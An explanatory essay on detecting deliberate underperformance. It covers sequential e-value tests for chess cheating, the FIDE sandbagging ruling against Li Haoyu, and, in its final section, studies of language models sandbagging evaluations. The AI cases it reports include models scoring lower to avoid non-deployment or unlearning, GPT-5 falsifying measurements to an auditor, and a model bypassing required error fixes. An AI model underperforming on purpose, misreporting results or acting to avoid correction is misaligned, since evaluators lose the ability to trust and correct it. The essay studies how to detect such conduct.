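Regan's z-scores apply to a set of games that the tester chose in advance. An official who suspects a player would rather check after every game and step in once the evidence is strong enough, which ordinary tests don't allow. Ramdas and Wang (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values*, describe a scientist who recalculates a p-value (the probability of a result at least this extreme by luck alone) after every few subjects and stops when it drops below 5%. Each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, but a scientist who keeps checking will typically get one eventually.

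Turk and Polson (2026), in *Chess Signatures of Play*, propose a test for secret engine help that avoids this problem. It uses an *e-process*, a running measure of evidence that a tester may check as often as she likes.

### Betting against an honest player

In *E-values as statistical evidence*, Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald (2026) explain e-processes as gambling. A bettor starts with $1 and bets on each game that the player isn't honest. Before each game, he sets a payout for every possible outcome. These payouts must average at most $1 per dollar staked if the player is honest. For example, if honest players make some mistake in half their games, he could receive $1.50 per dollar when it occurs and $0.50 when it doesn't. He stakes all his money each time, so his fortune is the product of the payouts per dollar so far.

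If the player is honest, the bettor can't expect a profit, no matter when he stops. Suppose he plans to quit once he has $100. If his chance of getting there were above 1%, he would end up with more than his starting $1 on average, which the condition on the payouts rules out. So a tester who raises the alarm when his money reaches $100 has at most a 1% chance of ever accusing an honest player, however many games she watches. In general, raising the alarm at 1/α dollars keeps the false-alarm rate at or below α, a result known as Ville's inequality.

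A tester with a specific suspicion can use the likelihood ratio of each game's outcome as the payout. The time to an alarm then depends on *c*, the average natural logarithm of the payout when the suspicion is true. The logarithm of the evidence grows by about *c* per game, so the number of games needed is roughly

*n* ≈ log(1/α) / *c*

If *c* is negative, the evidence tends to shrink and the alarm will probably never sound.

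Checking continually can even reduce the amount of data needed. In an example from Ramdas and Wang, distinguishing a fair coin from one that lands heads 60% of the time, with a 5% risk of error either way, takes 280 tosses if the number is fixed in advance. A sequential test that can also stop early to conclude that the coin is fair needs about 139 on average.

A low value doesn't show that the player is honest. As Chugg and colleagues point out, a bettor who never bets makes no money even when the player is cheating.

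### A simulated player with engine help

Turk and Polson's test looks for good moves that come just after hard positions, as they might if a player consulted an engine whenever she got stuck. For each game it calculates

½ × Σ *q*ₜ × (*c*ₜ₋₁ − *c*ₜ₊₁)

where *q*ₜ is the quality of move *t* and *c*ₜ is the difficulty of the position at that point (not the growth rate *c*). A good move adds most to the total when the position before it was much harder than the one after it. The test combines this figure with five similar ones into a score for how unusual the game is, and compares the score with those of 800 honest games. A completely typical game multiplies the evidence by 0.64. A game that only 1% of honest games would match multiplies it by 4.45.

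All of these games are simulated and contain no actual chess. A random process generates 40 difficulty values per game, and a formula turns them into 40 move qualities with some noise added. An honest player's quality falls as difficulty rises, while a cheat's improves one move after a hard position. Turk and Polson also simulate players as accurate as Magnus Carlsen, Awonder Liang and Hikaru Nakamura, but they use only published or typical accuracy figures, not the players' real games.

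In one simulated match with heavy engine help, the evidence passes 100 in the tenth game. Two of the ten games multiply it by 17.75 each, and the other eight together cut it nearly in half. The formula gives 17.75 for a game more unusual than all 800 honest ones, so no game can multiply the evidence by more than that unless the tester collects more honest games.

None of the 400 honest matches of up to 60 games raised an alarm, so the results are compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 0.75%. With heavy help, *c* was 0.313. The formula predicted an alarm after 14.7 games, and the simulated median was 14 games. With moderate help, *c* was 0.029 and the predicted wait was 158 games, yet 46% of matches raised an alarm within 60 games. The formula is a fair guide to the average wait, but the wait in any one match depends heavily on luck.

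In the simulation closest to real cheating, the player consults the engine only after the hardest positions in each game. The table shows the test's *power*, its chance of detecting the help, over a 40-game match.

| Altered moves per game (out of 40) | Altered moves in the match | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or fewer | up to 200 | near 0 |
| 8 | 320 | 0.15 |
| 12 | 480 | 0.79 |
| 20 | 800 | 1.00 |

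So a cheat could get help with one move in eight for 40 games and almost certainly escape detection by this test. Other tests miss other kinds of cheating. When Turk and Polson simulated a cheat who got a little help on every move, a simple measure based on average move quality and agreement with the engine distinguished her games from honest ones perfectly, while their own score did little better than guessing. They recommend using both.

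### What one good move is worth

A cheat may need fewer than five moves per game. Keren (2026), in *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?*, had the chess engine Stockfish play itself with both sides set to a strength of 1500, but let a full-strength version choose a few of White's moves. In the most successful method, the stronger version chose a move when the estimated gain from helping now was at least as large as the expected gain from waiting. Each average in the paper comes from a million games.

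| Help for White | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.515 |
| Five moves at random moments | 0.585 |
| One well-timed move | 0.705 |
| Two well-timed moves | 0.822 |

The improvement from one well-timed move is worth about 140 rating points by the Elo formula. It is more than twice as large as the improvement from five random ones, presumably because most moves don't decide the game.

Keren's experiment used only engines, but he compared them with human games on Lichess between players rated 1500 to 1520. When White had an expected score of 0.75 at move 30, the engines went on to average 0.81 and the humans 0.64. Keren therefore subtracts 0.08 from his result for one move to estimate roughly 0.63 for humans, a gain of about 85 rating points. That is still a large gain, and Turk and Polson's test would almost never detect the help behind it.

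### From helping to losing

Neither paper studies deliberate losing, so applying their results to it is an inference. A player who wants to lose probably needs to alter even fewer moves than a cheat does, because a deliberate mistake can give away a queen, while a cheat's altered move can gain at most the difference between the best move and the one the cheat would have played anyway, which is often small. One bad move can therefore lose a game, but Keren's figures for human players suggest that opponents rated around 1500 often fail to win good positions, so the player may have to blunder again.

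But each altered move is also easier to detect. Honest players often play the engine's top move, so one more such move is barely noticeable. They lose a level game with a single move much less often. Counting these decisive blunders would probably work better than using Turk and Polson's score, since a player who throws games has no particular reason to wait for a hard position.

As an invented example, suppose honest players of a certain rating make a decisive blunder in 30% of their games, and a player makes one in every game she throws. If the tester bets that the player is throwing every game, each game with a decisive blunder multiplies the evidence by 1/0.3, or 3.33. After three such games in a row the evidence is 37, and after four it is 123, past the threshold of 100. An honest player has a 0.8% chance of making a decisive blunder in each of her first four games.

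This bet is risky, though, because it assumes the player throws every game with a decisive blunder. One game without such a blunder multiplies the evidence by zero, and it stays at zero whatever happens in later games.

A more careful player might throw one game in five. She then makes a decisive blunder in all of those games and 30% of the rest, or 44% overall. A game with a blunder multiplies the evidence by 0.44/0.30, or 1.47, and one without multiplies it by 0.56/0.70, or 0.80. The average growth is

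*c* = 0.44 × log 1.47 + 0.56 × log 0.80 ≈ 0.0436

and log(100)/0.0436 comes to about 106 games. By then she has thrown about 21.

Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi (2026), in *Bayes, E-values, and Testing*, simulated a very similar case, in which an event has probability 0.5 under one hypothesis and 0.65 under the other. The formula predicted 100.8 observations, and the average over 200,000 runs was 103.5, with a standard deviation of 65.8. The true average for the chess player is therefore probably a few games above 106, with a standard deviation of about 70. The chance of an alarm in her first 40 games is less than one in ten.

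In *On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests*, Agrawal, Ram and Ramdas (2025) prove that any test with the same guarantee, if it is certain to catch her eventually, takes at least log(1/α)/*c* games on average, where *c* is calculated from the likelihood ratio. This limit applies when games are independent and the test uses only whether each game contained a decisive blunder.

The wait grows quickly as the player throws fewer games:

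| Share of games thrown | Games with a decisive blunder | Average games to an alarm | Games thrown by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 4 | 4 |
| 1 in 2 | 65% | 18 | 9 |
| 1 in 5 | 44% | 106 | 21 |
| 1 in 10 | 37% | 410 | 41 |
| 1 in 20 | 33.5% | 1,610 | 81 |

Each row assumes that the tester guessed the right share. If she doesn't know it, she can split her dollar, betting half on "every game" and half on "one in five", and add the two fortunes. She then needs five blunders in a row instead of four, or about 122 games instead of 106. She can't bet a full dollar on each and report whichever does better. Polson and colleagues illustrate the problem with a fair coin. If one bettor doubles his money on heads and another on tails, one of them is always ahead after the first toss.

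Knowing which games the player had a reason to lose would help much more. If she throws one game in five, always just before a prize tournament, a tester who decides in advance to look only at pre-tournament games needs four of them. Testing for a rarer kind of mistake would also help. If honest players made it in 5% of games instead of 30%, catching someone who throws one game in five would take about 22 games.

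The 1% guarantee doesn't hold if the tester notices a streak and then starts the calculation at its first game. An honest player with a 30% blunder rate has about a 43% chance of making four decisive blunders in a row somewhere in 100 games.

A threshold of 100 is also too lenient when few players throw games. If one player in 1,000 throws games this way, the evidence has to reach about 1,000 before guilt is as likely as innocence. Reaching 1,000 takes six thrown games in a row, or about 159 games for the player who throws one in five.

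### If the honest blunder rate is wrong

These guarantees depend on honest players blundering decisively in 30% of games. If an honest player's real rate is 40%, perhaps because she has switched to sharper openings, the bet designed for one thrown game in five returns an average of $1.07 per dollar, even though she isn't throwing any games.

This hardly matters for a single bet. According to *E-values as unnormalized weights in multiple testing* (2022), an average payout that is too high by some percentage raises the limit on errors by the same percentage. In an e-process, however, the excess compounds, so after 40 games the limit on false alarms is 13% instead of 1%. The logarithm of the evidence also grows by about 0.019 per game, so if the tester keeps watching, this honest player is certain to set off the alarm eventually, after about 240 games on average.

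Smaller errors in the assumed rate are also serious. If the true rate is 33%, an honest player watched indefinitely has about a 7% chance of triggering a false alarm. At 35% the chance is about 30%, and above 36.8% a false alarm is certain. A tester who estimates the rate from 100 of the player's earlier games, 30 of them with decisive blunders, can't rule out anything between about 21% and 39%. With 1,000 earlier games the range narrows to about 27–33%, but few players have that many recent games under the same conditions. Turk and Polson warn that improvement, new openings or a different time limit can make an honest player look unusual compared with her old games.

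Assuming too high a rate of honest blunders instead makes a cheat harder to catch. If the player honestly blunders in only 20% of games and throws one in five, she blunders in 36% overall. That is closer to the 30% the tester expects from an honest player than to the 44% expected from a cheat, so the evidence of cheating slowly shrinks even though she keeps losing deliberately.

One safeguard, described by Ramdas and Wang, is to test whether the blunder rate is *at most* some ceiling. An honest player whose true rate is below the ceiling then has at most a 1% chance of a false alarm. But this makes detection much slower. Catching the player who blunders in 44% of her games takes about 267 games on average with a ceiling of 35%, and about 1,400 with a ceiling of 40%.

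Even with the correct average blunder rate, a test can overstate the evidence if honest blunders come in clusters. Turk and Polson multiply their evidence as if games were independent, and they acknowledge that fatigue and momentum can make them dependent. Suppose an honest player blunders decisively in 30% of games overall but in 50% of those that follow a game with a blunder, because she gets upset. Her chance of blundering in four particular games in a row is 3.75%, not 0.8%. To allow for this, the tester has to divide by 0.5 instead of 0.3 for each blunder that follows a game with a blunder. Four blunders in a row then bring the evidence to only 27, and it takes six to pass 100.

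## The Li Haoyu ruling: thirteen losses in a row

A sequential test works only if the tester sets it up before the games, but a disciplinary panel usually takes up a case afterwards, because of the losing streak. In August 2024 the Chinese player Li Haoyu lost 13 games in a row at two tournaments. In July 2025 a panel of FIDE's Ethics and Disciplinary Commission decided by two votes to one that he had lost them on purpose, and banned him from FIDE-rated chess for six months. Chessdom's *Li Haoyu with a 6 months worldwide ban* (2025) reprints decision 9/2025 in full.

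FIDE's *Anti-Cheating Regulations* (2018) already listed sandbagging as a form of cheating. But Li's ban is probably the first FIDE has imposed for it, according to TarjeiJS's Chess.com news report, *FIDE Bans Former Chinese Chess Prodigy For Sandbagging*.

Li, born in 1989, was rated 2393 at the age of ten and finished second in the 1999 World Under-10 Championship. He then put his studies first, reached a peak rating of 2395 in 2011, and played no competitive chess from September 2012 to September 2022. On his return he beat Li Di, a grandmaster rated 2575, but about a year later his results collapsed. The table follows TarjeiJS, except for the first rating loss, which is the year's total minus the other losses.

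| Period | Score | Opponents | Rating points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3rd Binhai Open, 2023 | 3.5 out of 9 | rated 400–500 below him | about 97 |
| November 2023 | not reported | not reported | 42 |
| 2024, before August | 2.5 out of 9 | all rated more than 400 below him | 116 |
| August 2024, two events | 0 out of 13 | lowest rated 1790 | 138 |

According to the decision, Li's rating fell 400 points within a year, from 2379 to 1979. It was already down to about 2117 when the 13 losses began, so the two August tournaments caused about a third of the fall. The Chinese Chess Association, which asked FIDE to investigate, mentioned the fall together with these tournaments, as if they had caused all of it.

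### The evidence

Li lost all five of his games in a division of the Chinese Chess League and then all eight in the top group of the 4th Binhai Cup, an open tournament in Tianjin. His only point there came from a bye, which goes to a player left without an opponent. According to the Binhai arbiter, only two of his opponents were rated higher than he was. Open tournaments usually pair players who have similar scores, so after a few rounds Li was probably losing to the players who were doing worst in the group.

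The arbiter also reported that Li had plenty of time left in every game he lost. This rules out time trouble, the most common honest reason for a good player's sudden blunders. When investigators from FIDE's Fair Play Commission asked about it, Li said quick play was his style and he was saving time for critical positions. He also said he wanted to put pressure on his opponents, as he thought the former world champion Ding Liren had done, but his opponents had coped with it and won.

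These explanations don't fit together very well. Someone who saves time for critical positions should spend it when he reaches one, and a player who loses eight games has presumably reached several. The pressure theory is also odd, since an opponent can think during Li's turn only if Li takes one. Still, Li could have followed a bad plan honestly. Comparing his clock times with those from games he won, such as the one against Li Di, would have been a better check, but the decision reports no such comparison. If he had always played fast, his speed in August would be poor evidence that he lost on purpose.

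Particular moves could have been better evidence than the clock. In December 2024 the investigators asked Li to explain his play in certain positions. He gave an answer for each, and said he had tried his best in every game and had no reason to lose rating points. But the case file refers to "the positions he could not answer". The decision doesn't include any of these positions, so a reader can't tell whether they contained mistakes that a player of his strength would rarely make.

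TarjeiJS describes two of the games. In one, Li had a promising position before it collapsed, which often happens to honest players. The other is more suspicious because his 1790-rated opponent won on move 40 in a position that looks equal. If Li resigned there, it is hard to think of an innocent reason. But he may have run out of time just before the usual bonus at move 40, or the record may be missing the last moves. The arbiter's remark about spare time doesn't settle this, because it covers only the Binhai Cup. Li's group there was for players rated above 2000, so he probably met the 1790 player in the league.

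Kenneth Regan wrote a report for the investigators. He found that Li's Intrinsic Performance Rating, which is based on the quality of his moves, was extremely low, and he called Li's play in both tournaments a "markedly weak performance". This makes it unlikely that Li played well and then gave up good positions. It doesn't help much in deciding whether he lost deliberately or was a weak player, because deliberate mistakes lower the rating too.

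### Why two members convicted him

The majority found it "contrary to the ordinary course of events" that Li had failed to score even half a point against rated opponents in two tournaments. They also thought his moves made no sense for someone with so much time left. They accepted that a player can have a terrible tournament, and that a few losses can lead to more, but concluded that this could not explain Li's losses. They called his defence illogical and said intentional defeat was the only plausible explanation.

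They reached this conclusion without Regan's report. The investigators had asked for the report but had not relied on it in their conclusions, so it wasn't part of the case against Li, and the panel decided not to consider it. The majority offered no view on whether the report was reliable.

The panel treated the allegations as uncontested because Li didn't answer its letters, but he had contested them in emails to the investigators a few months earlier. By not replying to the panel, he may have lost the chance to produce evidence of illness or some other honest reason for playing badly, but his silence is weak evidence that he threw the games. A chess coach facing a six-month ban from playing may just not think a reply is worth the trouble.

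### The dissent

Khaled Arfa, the third member of the panel, would have acquitted Li. He held that an accused player gets the benefit of any doubt, and he thought the case against Li left a lot of it.

His main argument was that Li's ten-year absence fully accounted for the losses. The absence certainly makes the old rating doubtful. A rating doesn't change while a player is inactive, so 2379 mostly measured Li's strength before 2012. But a returning player should improve with practice, and Li's results got worse for a year. The win against Li Di is also evidence against the explanation. By the Elo formula, a player of 1850 strength would beat someone rated 2575 about once in 66 games, so Li was probably still a good deal stronger than 1850 in 2022. However, this is only one game, and people remember it because it was surprising. A player can also decline for reasons other than absence.

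Arfa also called the motive speculation. Nobody had shown that Li lowered his rating to enter tournaments for weaker players. Rediff's *FIDE Bans Chinese Chess Player For Sandbagging* (2025) likewise notes that the decision names no such tournament that Li entered afterwards. His new rating of 1979 put him just below the limit of 2000 for the top Binhai group, so he might have hoped for an easier group the next year. But almost any rating is just below some limit, and a long losing streak may well drive away a coach's pupils. Some federations avoid having to judge motive by removing the reward for a lower rating. In India, according to Rediff, a player who has crossed an event's rating limit can't enter events below that limit for 36 months.

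Arfa accepted Li's explanation that his fast play was a strategy that had failed. He wrote that a panel can't infer guilt from fast play because no rule prohibits it. No rule does, but legal behaviour can still be evidence. The strength of that evidence depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more likely fast play is from someone losing deliberately than from someone trying to win. Neither side had figures for that.

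Arfa relied on Regan's report only for its warnings. Regan had written that nobody had validated his model for the lower extreme of the bell curve, and that the performance figures were "not for judgment". This fits how he built the model, adjusting its z-scores to be accurate for players who do suspiciously well. The warnings are a good reason not to convict Li on the report, but they don't justify acquitting him, because the majority hadn't used the report.

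### The chance of 13 straight losses

Neither side calculated how unlikely the losses were. If *q* is the chance of losing each game and the games are independent, the chance of losing all 13 is *q*¹³. Choosing *q* is the hard part, since it depends on Li's strength in August 2024 and the strength of his opponents.

Li's rating loss gives a rough estimate of his opponents' strength. FIDE uses a K of 20 for a player like him. He scored nothing and lost 138 rating points, so his expected score must have been 6.9 out of 13, or 0.53 per game. At a rating of 2117, that means his opponents were rated about 2095 on average. The middle column below shows the strength that would give each chance of losing against such opponents, ignoring draws.

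| Chance of losing each game | Li's strength | Chance of 13 straight losses |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | about 2395 | 2 in 100 billion |
| 50% | about 2095 | 1 in 8,000 |
| 80% | about 1855 | 1 in 18 |

Luck cannot explain the losses if Li was playing at his peak rating, shown in the first row, but at the rating in the last row they are just two weeks of poor results. The two ratings differ by 540 points, and Li's rating had already fallen by more than 250 points before the first of these games.

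Accounting for draws makes the losing streak more suspicious. If evenly matched players draw 30% of their games, each loses 35%, and the chance of a given player losing 13 in a row is about 1 in 850,000. But some of his opponents may have been improving children whose ratings hadn't caught up with their strength.

Li's other recent results ought to be the best evidence of his strength. In the 2023 Binhai Open he scored 3.5 out of 9 against players rated roughly 1870 to 1970, about what a player rated 1850 would score. In 2024 he scored 2.5 out of 9 against players all rated below about 1835, which is what a player rated below 1670 would score. Such a player would lose 92% of games against the August opponents and would have about a 1 in 3 chance of losing all 13.

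If the earlier results were honest, the 13 losses need no special explanation. If Li had been losing on purpose since 2023, the earlier results don't show his real strength, and the 13 losses are part of a long, patient campaign. The majority's findings don't discuss the earlier tournaments. They treat two tournaments without a draw as extraordinary, which they are only if Li was still at least a fairly strong player.

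How much the losses should persuade a doubter also depends on Li's assumed strength. Suppose one player in 1,000 is a sandbagger, and that a sandbagger would certainly lose all 13 games. The streak then raises the probability that Li was sandbagging to 89% if he would lose half his games when trying to win, but to less than 2% if he would lose 80% of them.

All these figures treat the games as independent, an assumption that is especially unlikely to hold during a losing streak. A player who has lost six in a row may stop preparing or caring. Suppose Li would normally lose half his games against these opponents, but had a one-in-ten chance of being in terrible form for the whole fortnight, when he would lose 80%. His average chance of losing a game is then 53%. If each game were independent, the probability of thirteen losses at that rate would be about 1 in 3,800. If his form lasted the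 whole fortnight, it would be about 1 in 180. The majority recognised that losses can cause more losses, but gave no reason why this could not explain Li's.

### Comfortable satisfaction

Criminal courts usually require proof beyond reasonable doubt, while civil courts usually require only that a claim be more likely true than not. Sports tribunals mostly use a standard between the two, called *comfortable satisfaction*. FIDE (2021) defines it the same way in its fair-play rules for supervised online events, and asks the panel to bear in mind how serious the allegation is.

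FIDE's *Fair Play Regulations* (2024) treat a confidence of 99% to 99.9% as meeting the standard of the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS), which hears international appeals from sports bodies. For in-person games, they presume cheating when a z-score is above 5.00, which an honest player would reach about once in 3.5 million tries, and the player must then prove his innocence. The regulations took effect in November 2024, after Li's games, and they set no matching threshold for play that is too weak, so the Fair Play Commission had to prove its case.

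The 99% figure is still a useful benchmark. If one player in 1,000 is a sandbagger, 13 losses are enough to reach 99% only if Li would have lost no more than about 41% of the games when playing honestly. For 99.9%, the limit is about 35%. The clock times and the disputed moves could provide some of the missing evidence, but nobody has measured how much either adds.

Arfa thought the evidence fell short of the standard of comfortable satisfaction. The majority found Li guilty "beyond any reasonable doubt", a much higher standard than they needed to meet. That finding is difficult to reconcile with a case in which the reference strength was uncertain by several hundred points and one of the three judges was in doubt.

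The majority based this finding partly on earlier cases that the investigators had cited. Two were CAS cases about football clubs. According to the investigators' summary, CAS ruled in Pakruojo that a tribunal could hold a player responsible for "presumed" match-fixing when it couldn't establish actual fixing, and in Skënderbeu it accepted "indirect" fixing, without proof that the accused was directly to blame. In a third case, CAS dismissed an appeal by the basketball club BC Arsenal. The fourth came from the 2012 London Olympics, where badminton officials disqualified four women's doubles pairs for trying to lose group matches.

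These cases are of limited help with Li. A club may be responsible for a fixed match even if nobody knows which of its players fixed it, but Li made all of his own moves, and the only doubt is whether he meant to lose. The badminton case is the closest, because it also concerned players who seemed not to be trying. But anyone could see from the draw why a pair might prefer to lose, and sometimes both sides in a match were serving into the net. A panel can use these precedents to work out what it has to prove, but they aren't evidence that Li lost on purpose.

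### Losing on purpose or not trying

The majority considered whether Li was weak or losing deliberately, but not whether he simply wasn't trying. That explanation fits the evidence at least as well as theirs.

Fast play alone could have weakened Li considerably. Regan found that players lose about 240 rating points in rapid games and 575 in blitz. If Li was as strong as his August opponents but moved at rapid speed while they took their time, he would have played like someone rated about 1855 and lost about 80% of his games, as in the last row of the table. At blitz speed he would have lost about 96%, and his chance of losing all 13 would have been better than even. Even at his peak strength of 2395, blitz speed would have brought him down to about 1820, with about a 1 in 11 chance of losing all 13. Regan's figures come from games in which both players were short of time, so these estimates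 are rough, and the decision doesn't say how fast Li moved. But a bored player who moved at blitz speed in slow games could have lost all 13 without wanting to lose any of them.

The investigators' conclusion was closer to this than to sandbagging. They were comfortably satisfied that Li "did not play his games with due respect", and proposed to convict him of improperly affecting the outcome of a competition. The panel instead found a breach of Article 11.7(e)(ii) of the ethics code, which, according to TarjeiJS, prohibits conduct likely to harm the integrity of a game or the reputation of chess. Thirteen careless losses might well cause such harm, so a panel could have punished Li under this article without deciding what he intended.

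But it called the offence sandbagging, which FIDE's 2024 regulations define as deliberately playing below one's ability in order to lower one's rating and have a better chance in a later event. A player who just isn't trying lacks that purpose, and the panel had no evidence that Li had it. The facts make it fairly likely that Li could have played better than he did in August 2024, though even this depends on how far he had declined. They don't show that he was aiming to lose, and Arfa was probably right that the charge of sandbagging was unproven.

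### After the ruling

Li had 21 days to appeal, at a fee of 500 euros, and it is not clear whether he did. FIDE's *List of Decisions* shows only the guilty verdict and the six-month ban, but the list doesn't reliably record appeals. For example, it still gives grandmaster Kirill Shevchenko's original penalty, a three-year ban with one year suspended, although FIDE (2025) announced a final decision that also took away his title. Li's ban ended in January 2026 unless an appeal changed it.

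No later FIDE ruling on sandbagging appears to be public. The commission has continued to decide other cheating cases, including one from the 2025 Ljubljana Chess Festival. The accused player in that case also sent no reply, according to FIDE's *Cheating at ‘Ljubljana Chess Festival 2025’* (2026).

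## Language models told that a high score has consequences

A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, can take the same test as often as a tester likes. The tester can give the test once as normal and once with a notice that a high score will have an unwanted consequence, such as the developer not releasing the model. FIDE's panel couldn't ask Li Haoyu to replay his 13 games with nothing to gain from losing. Sumo's ranking rules gave economists a similar comparison, but with a language model the tester creates the incentive.

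If a model gets 95% of the questions right normally but 40% when told that a high score has consequences, it can evidently do most of them, so genuine weakness doesn't explain the lower score. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) calculates a "sandbagging score" by comparing results under these two conditions.

A notice can also lower a score by distracting the model, because it lengthens the prompt with material unrelated to the questions. A good control is to reverse the notice, so that a low score brings the consequence. The wording stays nearly the same, so if only the original version lowers the score, distraction probably isn't the cause.

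### The arithmetic test of 2024

The best-known version comes from *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (December 2024), by Meinke and colleagues at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception. As Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues describe it in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), the prompt gave the model the goal of advancing human progress through mathematical research. The model also learned that the developers wouldn't put it into use if it answered more than 50% of the questions correctly. A model pursuing that goal therefore had a reason to underperform.

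It did worse with this information than without it. In its *reasoning trace*, the text that a model produces while working towards an answer, it also wrote that it needed to underperform. The paper concluded that five models were capable of scheming, which means covertly pursuing a goal that their developers don't share. The models were OpenAI's o1, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. That conclusion draws on several tests besides the arithmetic one. Developers have long since replaced all five models.

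### Newer models

Apollo Research tested GPT-5 in 2025, before OpenAI released it. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that the model sometimes sandbagged to avoid losing capabilities that would help it achieve a long-term goal. The post gives no rate for this sandbagging, but the average rate of covert actions of all kinds across 24 test environments was 2.46% for GPT-5 and 5.12% for o3, an earlier OpenAI model.

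In one of Apollo's tests, the model had to report measurements to an auditor, and accurate figures could lead regulators to shut the organisation down. GPT-5 falsified the measurements in 3.4% of runs when the prompt simply stated a goal and in 21% when the goal was strongly worded. Because the rate depends on the prompt as well as the model, a single figure for how often GPT-5 deceives would mean little.

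OpenAI now treats sandbagging as a research topic in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. The card for GPT-5.6 has a section on it, which OpenAI supplements with an outside evaluation by Apollo. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns more generally that finding no failures in its tests of the model's conduct doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

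### Comparing the two scores

In *Propensities Please*, Haroen, Lorkowski and colleagues (2026) asked Kimi K2.6, a model that anyone can download, a set of data-analysis questions. In one condition, each question came with a note saying that the task was a proxy for dangerous capabilities and that a high score would suggest the model could sabotage research. They had also prompted the model to underperform covertly, so the experiment tests the method rather than Kimi's usual behaviour.

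Without the note, Kimi underperformed in none of 132 runs. With it, Kimi underperformed in 43% of 110 runs, or about 47. The standard test for a difference between two proportions is

z = (p₂ − p₁) / √( p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) )

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of runs, and p is the rate in both conditions combined. Here p is 47/242, or 0.194, so the bottom line comes to 0.051 and z is 0.427/0.051, or 8.4.

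That z-score is too high, because Haroen and colleagues kept only questions that Kimi had answered correctly without the note, so genuine mistakes could lower its score only when the note was present. The reasoning traces suggest that such mistakes were rare. Kimi underperformed about 6% of the time when it expressed doubt about the note in its trace, and about 95% of the time when it accepted the note. If the 6% were all genuine mistakes, that rate would produce about seven in 110 runs, compared with the 47 cases of underperformance observed.

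When both conditions use the same questions, a tester can get a more sensitive test by counting the answers that changed. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right without a notice and 68 with it. The formula gives a z-score of 1.9, which is borderline. But if 14 answers went from right to wrong and only 2 from wrong to right, the z-score for the changes is (14 − 2)/√16, or 3.0. This works only if the tester keeps the questions that the model got wrong without the notice.

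A small amount of sandbagging is still hard to detect. A tester who doesn't match questions across conditions needs about 1,100 questions in each condition for an 80% chance of detecting a drop in score from 80% to 75%.

### Why the score dropped

A reliable drop in score proves that the model could have done better, but several motives could explain it. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on investigating bad behaviour by AI systems, distinguishes misalignment, where the system knew it was violating the user's intent and went ahead anyway, from mistakes, where it did harm without realising. A model that takes the notice as a request for a low score has made a mistake in this sense, even though it chose its wrong answers on purpose.

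A model may also score low because it makes little effort. The essay describes a coding task in which Kimi K2 Thinking had to deal with a large number of existing errors before it could submit its work. It bypassed this requirement in 13% of runs, often after remarking in its reasoning that fixing the errors would be a lot of work. Such laziness should lower the score about equally with and without a notice, so comparing the two scores mostly removes its effect. In sumo, by contrast, an opponent who was already safe had a reason to ease off in exactly the bouts under suspicion.

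### The comparison with ape language

Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, compare research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes sign language. The psychologist Herb Terrace had high hopes for his chimpanzee, Nim, until he reviewed recordings of the sessions and saw that the trainers were unconsciously prompting the right signs. Summerfield and colleagues think the prompts in many AI studies may cue models in a similar way.

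A clear example is the 2024 paper by van der Weij and colleagues that introduced the word "sandbagging" to AI research. The researchers told the model to give a wrong answer whenever a correct one might provide dangerous information, and it did. Summerfield and colleagues point out that this result may simply reflect models' tendency to follow instructions.

Other prompts have the same problem. One in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) threatens the model with shutdown if it does too well and tells it to get as many answers wrong as possible. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) uses a prompt that threatens deletion, tells the model it can give incorrect answers to avoid it, and supplies an incorrect answer. A lower score under either prompt is almost no evidence of whether the threat mattered. To test that, testers would have to remove the instruction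 and keep the threat.

Meinke and colleagues use a subtler test. They don't tell the model to answer wrongly, but they give it a goal and then a rule under which only a low score serves that goal. Summerfield and colleagues argue that whether this is scheming or obedience depends on how models choose between two conflicting goals, and that researchers haven't put forward a theory of how they choose. They suggest testing the same conflict in a harmless scenario, such as one where a model is instructed to recommend one dessert and then learns that another is better. Nobody would consider the model a threat to humanity for wavering between the two.

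*In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) claims to have answered the objection about instructions. It used prompts to make Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3 70B underperform. Replacing the reasoning behind each wrong answer with reasoning from a normal run restored the correct answer in 99.3% of cases. This is good evidence that the ability was intact and that the written reasoning determined the answer. It doesn't show why the models reasoned that way, because a model obeying an instruction would also write reasoning that leads to the wrong answer.

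### Tests that state no goal

The most direct reply to Summerfield and colleagues is to test whether a model still underperforms without a stated goal. Singh, Kroiz and colleagues did this in *Why Did My Model Do That?* (2026), using a variant of the arithmetic test. The model's task was just to complete the questions, but a documentation file said that a score above 50% would lead to *unlearning*, which is training that removes knowledge, instead of deployment. DeepSeek R1 sandbagged in 60.5% of runs and o3 in 31.6%, so a stated goal isn't necessary for sandbagging. When a score *below* 50% led to unlearning instead, the rate was 5 in 432.

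The ten questions were no harder than 8 × 12. In one trace, R1 works out all ten answers correctly, notes that full marks would put it over the threshold, and decides to get at least five wrong. Because R1 had already found the right answers, no statistics are needed to rule out inability in this run.

But in the same trace, the model repeatedly asks what the user wants, at one point writing, "Or are we to avoid being too good?" Singh and colleagues therefore changed the materials to make the user's intent clearer, without telling the model to do its best. In one version, they removed a sentence about wanting to see whether the model could be deployed, lengthened the documentation, and marked the section on consequences as for developers only. In another, they moved that section to a log of deleted text, with a comment that the policy still applied but models weren't supposed to see it.

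With these changes, sandbagging fell to 4.2% for R1 and to zero for o3. A model trying to escape unlearning should have kept sandbagging, because the threat remained. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* offers a plausible explanation for the confusion. During training, the details of a task usually help solve it, so a model may learn to treat a surprising document as an instruction.

The evidence is good for R1 but weaker for o3. Singh and colleagues say they are less sure about o3 because they couldn't read its full reasoning. Marking a section "for developers only" might also work as an instruction to ignore it. If so, we can learn little about the motive from the fact that the label removed sandbagging.

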